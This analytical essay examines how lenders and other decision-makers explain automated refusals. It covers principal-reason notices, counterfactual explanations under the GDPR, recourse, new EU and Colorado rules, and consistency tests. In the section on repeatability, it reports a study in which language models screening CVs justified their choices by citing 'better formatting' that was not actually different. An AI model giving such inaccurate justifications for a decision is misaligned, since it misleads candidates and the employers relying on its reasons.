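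A lender that compares refused applicants with people near the threshold must still choose which of those people to use. Agus Sudjianto, who helped design the Wells Fargo method, and Denis Burakov later studied this choice in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), using models that add together many small decision trees. They simulated credit records and a lender that refuses the riskiest 20 percent, then compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. They selected the 50 either at random or by how similar the model's trees treated them as being to the applicant. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refused applicants.

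When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the same comparison group but replaced the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation, the leading reason changed in only about 7 percent of cases. A lender could therefore alter fewer notices by improving its model than by changing the group it compares applicants with.

One simulated applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 percent of their available credit. The random group also used 53 percent on average, but just over half of its members had any late payments, so late payments were the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but this group used only 27 percent of its credit on average. Against them, the leading reason was the applicant's use of credit. (Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.)

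A notice that omits the direction of a factor could mislead the same applicant. Compared with the random group, the second-largest reason was the age of the applicant's credit file, which went back more than 24 years. The simulation contained a deliberately odd rule under which a young file lowers risk for people who use a lot of their credit. A notice stating "length of credit history" would be accurate and lawful, but this applicant would surely take it to mean that the history was too short.

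Sudjianto and Burakov also separate a factor's contribution to the score from what it reveals about risk. If an applicant's other records imply a 10 percent chance of default, and adding their credit card records raises it to 20 percent, the card records have raised the log-odds by 0.81. In the simulation, card use accounted for an average of 0.42 of refused applicants' log-odds gap, but it added only 0.19 once the rest of the record was known, because late payments and inquiries already reflected much of the same financial stress. Sudjianto and Burakov do not treat the second number as a reason for refusal. This fits the commentary, under which the reasons depend on what the lender scored, not on how informative it was.

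### Factors that act together

Shapley values have a weakness when two factors matter only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but only if both are present. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. For an applicant with all four problems, the total is 9.5.

If history switches before utilization, it adds nothing and the switch to high utilization then adds 4. In the reverse order, the history switch adds the 4, so each averages 2. The shares are therefore 3 for late payments, 2.5 for inquiries and 2 each for history and utilization, and a two-reason notice lists late payments and inquiries.

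Yet correcting utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. An applicant who missed approval by 3.5 would have been approved if utilization alone were corrected, but not if late payments alone were. If the credit bureau had recorded utilization wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

In the opposite case, also from Shanklin and colleagues, it doesn't work to rank each factor by how much the log-odds would fall if only that factor changed. Suppose the model adds the same penalty whether one or both of two factors are bad, and the applicant is bad on both. Fixing either factor alone leaves the penalty in place, so each gets a score of zero, and a notice could omit both even if their penalty was the largest in the calculation. That would be hard to reconcile with the ban on leaving out a principal reason. Shapley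 values handle this case sensibly by splitting the penalty equally between the two factors.

A longer notice with four reasons would cover all four factors in the first example, but it would not help with a model that has twenty factor groups. The lender could also treat history and utilization as one group, which would then receive the full 4 and come first. But the lender would have to describe the group specifically enough to satisfy the regulation, and an applicant who reads "credit history and utilization" would not learn that fixing either one is enough.

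### Three measures of faithfulness

A lender or auditor may not be able to settle these questions by measuring which explanation is most faithful to the model, because researchers have proposed many measures of faithfulness and some of them can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three well-known measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score in favour of its decision, so a higher score means stronger support for refusal. "Removing" a feature means replacing its value with the one in a reference profile, so the choice of profile also affects these tests.

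Infidelity applies to explanations that give every feature a number, $\phi_j$. It measures how badly those numbers predict what happens when the features change. If we remove one feature at a time from a model with $d$ features, it is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big(\phi_j - \big[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus j})\big]\Big)^2$$

where $x^{\setminus j}$ is the applicant without feature $j$. Lower is better.

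The sufficiency of a set $R$ of named features is $s(x) - s(x^{R})$, where $x^{R}$ keeps only those features. A low value is good because it means the named features alone nearly reproduce the score.

Comprehensiveness is $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$, where $x^{\setminus R}$ is $x$ without the features named in the explanation. A high value is good because it means the score depended heavily on those features.

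The proof uses an invented model with four yes-or-no features and an applicant who has all four. The applicant's score is 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations compete, each naming the two features to which it gives the highest numbers:

| Explanation | Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
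|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A is perfect by the first measure, since its numbers match the four drops exactly. But an applicant with only features 1 and 2 would score 1 out of 20, so A is the worst of the three on sufficiency. B is best on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. Any two of the measures rank at least one pair of explanations differently, which completes the proof.

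The model in the proof is artificial, and we can't infer from the result how often the measures conflict in real lending. But adding a feature never lowers the model's score, which is the kind of behaviour Nair and colleagues recommend for credit models. The measures disagree about which explanation is best because features interact. For a score that only adds up points, the true contributions do at least as well as any other list on all three measures.

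The credit example with 4, 3 and 2.5 has the same problem. A notice naming late payments and inquiries scores highest on sufficiency, because an applicant with only those two problems would have 5.5 of the original 9.5, more than with any other pair. A notice naming late payments and utilization scores highest on comprehensiveness, because removing those two lowers the log-odds by 7, while removing late payments and inquiries lowers them by 5.5. An auditor could fail either notice by choosing the other measure.

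Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures test different claims, rather than measuring the same quantity more or less well. An explanation that names two features might mean that the decision depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it. Their conclusion seems right, and it implies that people, rather than better software, have to decide what "principal reason" means in a notice.

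The criterion used to assess disclosed reasons also affects how to read tests of commercial products. FinRegLab, a research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess on a 2023 study of explanation tools for consumer lending. Shanklin and colleagues note that the study used different criteria for assessing the reasons these tools disclose. A lender that buys a tool because it did well in a test needs to know which criterion the test used, and whether that criterion matches what the lender's notices are supposed to tell people.

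### What naming a feature assumes

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that even when a notice describes the model correctly, its usefulness depends on four assumptions that lenders rarely justify.

One assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose the applicant with 375 points learns that income was a reason and moves from a job that pays $45,000 to one that pays $50,000. The extra income adds 25 points, which would have been exactly enough, but the move also resets the years in the job from three to zero. That takes away 30 points, so the score falls to 370. If the applicant had stayed in the old job for another year and received a $3,000 raise, the score would have reached 400. The applicant can't know this unless the notice also mentions years in the job.

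Another assumption is that features can be put on a common scale using the lender's data alone. A year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different reasons. This problem applies less to the CFPB's example methods, which compare points, not years or dollars. But points measure what a factor is worth to the lender, and Barocas and colleagues are right that this may have little to do with how hard the factor is for a particular applicant to change.

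Explanations also tend to leave out the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance should not stay in the old one just to qualify for a loan. The explanations rely on the model staying the same, on more of a good thing always helping, and on yes and no being the only outcomes. But lenders retrain their models, so the advice may be out of date by the time the applicant follows it. If a model prefers people with two to four years in a job to people with five or more, an applicant given "length of employment" as a reason can't tell whether theirs was too short or too long. The applicant may also care about the interest rate, and the reasons for being refused a cheap loan can differ from the reasons for being refused an expensive one.

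Most of these objections concern the educational purpose of the notice, and matter less if the notice is meant to justify the decision. Barocas and colleagues suggest that someone refused for reasons beyond their control may particularly need to know that, so that they can contest the decision. A method that picked out only the features easiest to change would conceal those reasons.

They also worry about the power that partial disclosure gives lenders. A lender that can choose between several defensible methods could run all of them and adopt whichever produces the least embarrassing reasons. No single notice would reveal this, so an auditor would need to know which methods the lender had tried and when it chose one.

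### What the text leaves to the lender

The legal text alone is enough to identify some violations. A notice fails if it names a factor that the model does not use, names a broader factor than the one the model uses, or gives only a low score as the reason. An auditor can check for all three with a model of any complexity.

Checking whether a notice left out a principal reason requires several further decisions. A lender could adopt the testable property that every refused applicant's notice names the four factor groups with the largest positive baseline Shapley shares, measured against the average applicant who scored between 400 and 420. Anyone with access to the model and the application records could verify it. But the lender would have chosen the number four, the groups, the 20-point band and the equal division of joint effects. The regulation specifies none of these, although the commentary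 gives some support to the number four and the 20-point band.

The commentary does put one limit on the lender's freedom. Besides its two example methods, it allows any other that produces "substantially similar" results to either of them. For a points formula, an auditor can run the lender's method beside the official ones and count how often the reasons differ, but there is no numerical threshold for how much difference is too much. If two ways of choosing barely passing applicants give a third of people a different leading reason, their results are hard to call substantially similar to each other, but each might still be close enough to one of the official methods.

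The comparison can't be made directly for a model with interactions, because both example methods start from the applicant's score on each factor. When history and utilization add 4 only in combination, neither has a score of its own. Shapley values or changing one factor at a time can give each factor a score, but the lender would then be using its preferred method to build the benchmark that an auditor is supposed to judge it against. The CFPB could fix this by adding an example with two interacting factors to its commentary and stating which ones the notice should name.

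## Saying what change would have altered the decision

A list of principal reasons shows refused applicants which factors counted against them, but not what different facts would have led to approval. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice suggested that a company could explain some automated decisions under the GDPR by telling people how a change in their data would have altered the result.

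### A phone contract in Vienna

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month after a credit agency, now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had assessed her automatically and found her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet the information the agency sent her, including a score, indicated very good credit standing. The agency told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK was entitled to more information. The agency sent nothing further, so she asked Vienna's administrative court to enforce the ruling.

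The Vienna court appointed an expert to advise on what the agency should hand over. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also proposed giving CK a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check the explanation. A false account of the formula would probably not fit other people's scores. The court worried that without such a check, any company could send people incorrect information.

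The Court of Justice held that the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" entitles a person to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must cover what was actually applied, so if the profile that led to CK's refusal differed from the result the agency sent her, the agency has to explain the difference.

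Neither a "complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency could therefore have disclosed the expert's formula and still have broken the law. It also could not argue that its model was too complicated to explain.

Paragraph 62 of the judgment suggests that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have led to a different result. The court doesn't have to accept this kind of explanation, and it may also accept others.

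The Court of Justice did not give CK a right to see other people's scores. It held that her right to check her own data comes from a different part of the GDPR's article on access. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake. CK might therefore see all, some or none of the expert's list. An official could use the full list to check the explanation on her behalf, but the judgment does not describe how.

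### The nearest input with a different decision

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed explanations of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without publishing the model. Their counterfactual explanation describes the input closest to the person's own that would have produced a different decision. For a refused applicant with data $x$, it is

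$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \text{approve}$$

where $f$ is the decision model and $d$ measures the distance between two sets of data.

The invented lender's applicant scored 375 and needed 400. With everything else unchanged, any one of these would have been enough:

- an income of $50,000 instead of $45,000
- debt payments of 23.75 percent of income instead of 30 percent
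- no missed payments instead of one
- five and a half years in the job instead of three

Each statement is more informative than "length of employment" because it gives a direction and an amount. An auditor with access to the model can check each statement with a single run, which makes it a paired-case property. Checking that a change is the nearest one requires a search, and the answer depends on how the lender measures distance.

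If we consider only income and debt payments, the applicant could have changed the decision by earning $5,000 more or by cutting debt payments by 6.25 percentage points. The simplest measure of distance adds up the changes, and the advice is whichever option has the smaller distance. If income is counted in thousands of dollars, the raise has a distance of 5 and the cut has a distance of 6.25, so the advice is to earn more. But if the lender's database records income in dollars, the raise has a distance of 5,000 and the advice is to cut debt payments, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

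Wachter and colleagues deal with units by dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, so half the people in the data are within that distance of the median. Suppose it is $10,000 for income and 15 percentage points for debt payments.

| Distance measure | Raise income by $5,000 | Cut debt payments by 6.25 points | Advice |
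|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes, with income in thousands | 5 | 6.25 | Earn more |
| Sum of changes, each divided by its median absolute deviation | 0.50 | 0.42 | Owe less |

Ordinary straight-line distance, with income in thousands, gives a third answer, which is to earn about $3,050 more and cut debt payments by about 2.4 points. Infinitely many combinations of the two would bring the score to exactly 400. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several counterfactuals, which helps, but someone still has to choose them. Neither the GDPR nor the judgment specifies a distance measure.

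Paragraph 62 is also in some tension with the paragraph before it, which requires that people can understand which of their data the company used. If the lender's letter states only that an income of $50,000 would have led to approval, the applicant does not learn that a missed payment lowered their score by 60 points. If a credit bureau recorded that missed payment by mistake, the letter has left out the best ground for contesting the refusal. According to the Court of Justice, the main purpose of the right is to help people contest decisions. A list of how much each item would have had to change, like the four statements above, seems to fit the judgment better than the single nearest change.

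### Changes that people can make

The nearest input that would have altered the decision may involve a change that nobody could make. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam scores and earlier grades. For some Black students, the counterfactual included being white. The students could not use this as advice, but it is strong evidence that the model's predictions depend on race.

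Changing one input while holding the rest fixed can also describe an unrealistic situation. The applicant with 375 points earns $45,000 and pays $13,500 a year towards debts, which is the 30 percent in the formula. A raise would lower that percentage if the payments stayed the same. At an income of about $48,350, they would be 27.9 percent of income, and the score would reach 400. The applicant would need $50,000 only if debt payments rose in proportion to income. Otherwise, that figure overstates the necessary raise by about half. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) therefore argue that advice should be based on what causes what, rather than on distances between inputs. A lender can calculate how income affects the debt percentage, but it would have to estimate most other effects, such as the effect of a new job on late payments, and its estimates could be wrong.

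The model may also change between the refusal and the next application. A nearest counterfactual lands right on the threshold, so even a small change to the model can invalidate it. If the applicant gets the $5,000 raise but the lender has meanwhile increased its threshold to 410, the application will still fail. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) proposes searching for recommendations that would still work after a range of possible changes to the model. To allow for a 10-point rise in the threshold, the lender would have to advise a raise of $7,000, which may be more than the applicant turns out to need. The Court of Justice avoids this problem by referring to how different data would have affected a past decision, which a company can describe accurately without promising anything about the next one.

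### Recourse and responsiveness

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) define recourse as a person's ability to obtain the desired decision from a fixed model by changing inputs that they can change. To test for it, someone must first specify the possible changes. For example, age can only rise, a degree cannot be undone, and income might rise by at most $8,000 in a year. If $A(x)$ is the set of changes open to a person with data $x$, then that person has recourse when

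$$f(x + a) = \text{approve} \quad \text{for at least one } a \in A(x)$$

For some people, no change they could make would alter the decision. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this. The method works out every input the person could reach and runs the model on each one. If the model refuses all of them, the refusal is fixed, and no advice about that model can help. The method needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor can use it on any kind of model. In the paper's experiments with consumer finance data, some models gave some people fixed refusals, which their developers could easily have missed because ordinary accuracy measures do not reveal them.

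*Feature Responsiveness Scores*, by Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), applies the same idea to individual reasons. A feature's responsiveness is the share of the possible changes to it that would lead to approval. Suppose that, over the coming year, the applicant with 375 points could get a raise of $1,000 to $8,000, in whole thousands. They could also cut debt payments by up to five percentage points or stay in the job for another year, but the missed payment is recent and will stay on the record. Four of the eight possible raises are large enough for approval, so income has a responsiveness of 50 percent, if we ignore its effect on the debt percentage. The other three features score zero. Yet missed payments are the leading reason under the CFPB's first example method, which compares applicants with those who only just passed. A notice could lawfully give only this reason, even though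 the applicant could do nothing about it.

Cheon and colleagues counted how often this happens by training models on lending datasets and choosing reasons for each refused applicant with two popular explanation tools, SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and LIME, which uses an approximate model. They then checked whether any possible change to each named feature would have led to approval. Both tools produced some lists in which no change to a named feature would have done so. In some of these cases, no possible change would have reversed the refusal, but in others, changing a feature missing from the list would have worked.

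The counts depend on what the researchers assume people can do. In the example, allowing two years instead of one would make the missed payment drop off the record, and the applicant would qualify by waiting. Responsiveness also covers changes to only one feature at a time. If the largest possible raise were $4,000, all four features would have a responsiveness of zero, but that raise and another year in the job would together bring the applicant's score to 405. So a list of unresponsive reasons does not prove that a person has no recourse.

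A regulator could make this testable by requiring every refusal letter to name at least one feature with a responsiveness above zero, if one exists. The regulator would also have to publish the list of changes that count as possible, because lenders could otherwise pass the test by assuming that every applicant can double their income. The rule would help people who want to reapply, but lenders would still have to give the principal reasons for a refusal.

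### What legal experts made of explanations

Most of these proposals come from computer scientists. In *The Explanation Dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts and practitioners machine-generated explanations of a credit decision and asked them, through a questionnaire and follow-up interviews, how well the explanations met the GDPR's requirements. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. They also raised the conflict of interest between the company, which chooses the explanation, and the person who receives it.

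The sample was very small, so the study cannot show how common these views are among lawyers, let alone how a court would rule. It is more useful as a list of problems a lawyer might raise. The two main complaints are hard to fix together because adding information tends to make an explanation harder to follow, and the Court of Justice requires explanations to be concise.

### Article 86 and the Colorado law

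Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one clearly applies when a human makes the final decision with the software's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it will probably matter little until the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect.

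"Main elements of the decision" could mean the principal reasons, the facts that would have changed the result, or both. The article does not specify which, and it does not mention counterfactuals.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision in one of seven areas, including jobs, housing, lending and insurance. After an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also tell people how to find out what data the system used, how to correct false data, and how to ask for human review, which it must provide if "commercially reasonable". The provision on these disclosures does not mention the reasons for the outcome or what would have changed it.

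| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with significant effects | Based on a listed high-risk system's output, even if a person decides | Materially influenced by an automated system, in seven areas |
| When the person receives it | On request, normally within a month | On request, with no stated deadline | Within 30 days of an adverse decision, without asking |
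| What it must contain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The decision, the system's role and the person's rights |

CK would probably have received nothing under the Colorado law, because phone service is not one of the seven areas it covers. That might change if the contract included an instalment plan for a handset, which the state's draft rules would treat as a financial service. Colorado also lets an organisation withhold a trade secret as long as it notifies the person, whereas in the EU the organisation must show the material to an authority or a court.

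Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 to fill in the details. He published a draft on 11 August 2026 and an interim draft on 6 October, and invited comments until 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, expected the final version only shortly before the deadline and asked for another twelve months to comply. The law firm Davis Polk says the January start depends on the attorney general finishing in time.

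The August draft adds the reasons that the statute leaves out. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require organisations to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. An organisation that cannot explain how its system influenced a decision would be in breach; complexity is similarly no excuse under the GDPR. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but "internal standards" would not. These requirements resemble those of Regulation B, and the applicant with 375 points would not learn the direction or size of any change that would have altered the decision.

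A few provisions in the draft come closer to a counterfactual. If one fact triggered an automatic refusal, the organisation must disclose that fact. A sample letter tells an applicant for a housing grant that their income is above the programme's limit of $75,000, so the applicant knows what would have removed the obstacle. If information was missing, the letter must list what the organisation would need to make a decision. But another example tells a tenant that a risk score of 82 out of 100 led to a higher deposit, without giving the score at which the deposit goes up.

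Contestability's *Making review rights usable* illustrates the difference with an example from Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the interim draft. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the applicant learns that the employer's records showed four months of relevant experience and the employer required twelve, they can check the records or argue that the employer misjudged an earlier job.

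Businesses object to revealing more. The interim draft would let people obtain their final scores on request, and Crenshaw warns that someone could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. With a formula as simple as the invented lender's, five applicants with sufficiently varied data could pool their scores and solve a set of equations to recover all five numbers in it. Reverse-engineering a model with hundreds of interacting inputs would take far more people. Crenshaw would have organisations disclose only the categories of data behind a score, which would tell applicants even less than a list of principal reasons does.

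California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the California rules entitle people to learn how a system processed their information, including its parameters and its output. But the rules cover only systems that decide without real human involvement, so a lender whose staff properly review each score would not be covered.

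Colorado's August draft also allows an organisation to tell people how their result compares with others', which is an optional version of what the expert in Vienna wanted. The organisation could, for instance, list the system's five most common outputs and the percentage of people who received each, without revealing anyone else's data. This could have shown CK whether her score was unusual, but she would have needed the data behind the other scores to check whether the agency had described its formula truthfully.

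## Treating like cases alike

With the data behind other people's scores, CK could also have checked whether the credit agency treated people like her the same way it treated her. Companies often promise this consistency when they replace staff with software, but "consistency" can refer to at least four testable properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Suppose Ana and Ben apply to the invented lender. Ana earns $50,000 and Ben earns $49,000. Both spend 30 percent of their income on debt, have missed one payment and have been in their jobs for three years. Ana scores exactly 400, so the lender approves her. Ben scores 395, so it refuses him.

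| Property | What it requires for Ana and Ben | Closest legal idea |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Running the model again on Ben's data gives the same answer | Ban on arbitrary decisions |
| Similar treatment | Their results differ no more than Ana and Ben themselves do | Equality before the law |
| Monotonicity ("all the more so") | If the lender approves Ben, it also approves Ana | Precedent |
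| Agreement between models | An equally accurate model would give Ben the same answer | Ban on arbitrary decisions |

The duty to treat like cases alike mainly binds courts and public bodies. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes everyone equal before the law, and courts in common-law countries must follow the earlier decisions of higher courts. A private lender is mostly free to be inconsistent unless it breaks a specific law such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Failing a consistency test could therefore create legal trouble for a benefits agency but only a business problem for a bank.

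### Repeatability

The lender's formula is repeatable, since it gives Ben a score of 395 every time. But a language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so an employer who asks it to rate the same CV twice may get two different ratings.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested whether a model gives the same CV the same verdict each time. Four models each scored 572 CVs seven times for jobs in 11 occupations, with no change to the text. The verdict ("fit" or "not fit") differed from the CV's most common verdict 1.7 percent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.6 percent of the time with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

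Shortlists were much less stable. For each job, the researchers took the five CVs with the highest average scores and counted how many fell out of the top five in a single run. On average, 18.3 percent fell out with GPT-6.1 Sol and 29.6 percent with GPT-6 Luna, partly because many CVs tied near the cut-off. An employer could not have avoided this by turning off the randomness, because both models accept only the default randomness setting when they reason before answering.

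Laya, an open model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text, was the only model to give identical results in all seven runs. It was also the least useful, and on another set of CVs it distinguished suitable candidates from unsuitable ones barely better than chance. Adding one line to shortlisted candidates' CVs, with a name or a detail such as gender, removed 12 to 24 percent of them from the shortlist.

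Hard legal questions can produce even more instability. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three language models which side should win in each of 500 United States appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. They put each question to each model 20 times, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. These models are now old and the researchers chose hard cases, so the figures are a poor guide to routine decisions by current models.

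A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument, and the judges in the original cases had differed in the same way. But a judge may not leave the result to chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin, and whom the state's Supreme Court removed from office.

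Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), models' overall scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed over ten repetitions, yet small models answered only about 50 to 80 percent of the questions consistently. A company could pass a repeatability test by storing the model's first answer and returning it whenever the same application is resubmitted. Ben's first answer would still have depended on chance, so an auditor should run the test with stored answers switched off.

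Repeatability also covers only identical inputs. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) made pairs of CVs that described the same qualifications in different words, and added signs of race and gender such as names or awards. The models could answer that neither candidate was better. For a nurse practitioner job, GPT-5 did so 84 percent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 54 percent. Some models justified their choice by citing "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. Since the CVs in each pair differed in both wording and demographic signals, we can't tell from these figures which of the two affected the choice.

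### Similar people

Ramadan and colleagues use "individual fairness" for pairs of people who differ only in protected characteristics. The original definition, from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, covers every pair. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the lender approves a person with data $x$. Let $d(x,y)$ be a number from 0 to 1 for how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. The condition is

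$$|p(x) - p(y)| \le L \cdot d(x,y)$$

for all pairs, where $L$ is a constant. Dwork and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves the distance to do all the work.

Ana's chance of approval is 1 and Ben's is 0. With $L = 1$, the lender passes only if Ana's extra $1,000 of income counts as the largest possible difference between two applicants. Any fixed threshold has this problem when applicants are close together on either side of it.

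This is why Dwork and colleagues use models that make random choices. Suppose the lender refuses everyone below 350, approves everyone above 450 and decides at random in between, with the chance of approval rising by one percentage point for each extra point. Ana's chance is now 50 percent and Ben's is 45 percent, so the lender passes if the distance between them is at least 0.05. But the model is no longer repeatable. If Ana applied twice with the same data, she would get different answers half the time. The lender's scores can still have both properties, since Ana's and Ben's differ by only five points, but its decisions cannot.

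The main objection to this condition is that defining the distance requires answering the whole legal question. Suppose Ana had spent the past year caring for a baby and had just started a new job. The formula would give her no points for time in the job, 30 fewer than Ben. The lender may pass if the distance counts a career break as a real difference, but it fails if a regulator decides that such breaks should not count, because Ana and Ben are then almost the same for this purpose. Lawyers would argue about whether career breaks may count, and someone has to settle that before the test can begin.

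Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that finding the distance is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They would have a regulator impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they want it to be public so that people can argue about it. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions asking a human arbiter instead, who would then be answering the legal question pair by pair. Existing law settles small parts of that question. Under Regulation B, for instance, a difference in sex must not count as a difference.

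Even with an agreed distance, checking every pair is impractical. A million applicants form about 500 billion pairs, and *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that testing a sample cannot guarantee that the condition holds for every pair.

European courts require decision-makers to treat comparable situations alike and not to treat different situations alike without justification. The condition also covers only the first of these requirements, because it limits how differently a model treats people. A lender that refuses everyone satisfies it, whatever distance measure is used. Even the strictest limit would have missed the discrimination in *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000). Greece had barred a Jehovah's Witness from becoming a chartered accountant because he had been convicted of a crime for refusing to wear a military uniform. The European Court of Human Rights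 found discrimination because Greece had treated him like any other convicted criminal.

### All the more so

Lawyers often argue *a fortiori*, meaning that if a weaker claim succeeded, a stronger one must succeed too. In 2011 the philosopher John Horty turned this reasoning into a formal theory of precedent. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues developed the theory further and tested it on data in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2024).

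The theory starts with a list of relevant factors and, for each, the direction that favours a given outcome. For the lender, higher income, more years in the job, lower debt payments and fewer missed payments all favour approval. One applicant is at least as strong as another if the first is at least as strong on every factor. Approving someone commits the lender to approving everyone who is at least as strong, and refusing someone commits it to refusing everyone who is no stronger on any factor.

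If the lender approves Ben, it must therefore approve Ana, who has the higher income and matches him on everything else. It may still approve Ana and reject Ben. Her approval also does not determine the decision for someone who earns $60,000 but has missed two payments, because that person and Ana are each stronger on one factor.

A model is monotonic if improving a factor never makes the result worse. The lender's formula is monotonic, since more income always adds points and another missed payment always subtracts them. The lottery's results are not, because if the lender draws separately for each applicant, it will refuse Ana and approve Ben 22.5 percent of the time.

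*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) shows that, for cases described by yes-or-no factors, a set of past decisions is free of contradictions under Horty's theory exactly when some monotonic model could have produced them all. So an auditor who has a lender's old files but no access to its model can look for an approved applicant who was weaker in every respect than a refused one. One such pair proves that the lender did not follow any monotonic rule based on those factors.

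Van Woerkom and colleagues measured how often real records obey this constraint. Their main example was data on 5,873 people from an investigation of COMPAS, software that United States courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. They treated each person as a precedent whose outcome was whether that person reoffended within two years. Youth and previous offences counted as reasons to expect reoffending. Only 8.1 percent of the cases were consistent with all the others.

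A few unusual people caused most of the contradictions. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences who did not reoffend. Treating his case as a binding precedent would imply that nobody with a milder record on every factor would reoffend, but 1,765 such people did. When the researchers reduced the data to age and previous offences, and replaced the real outcomes with a simple rule's predictions, consistency rose to 100 percent.

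This difference makes sense because reoffending is something people do, not a decision that follows precedent. Loan repayment is similar, since some strong applicants default and some weak ones repay. A model trained on such outcomes may not be monotonic, so a developer who wants that property usually has to build it in.

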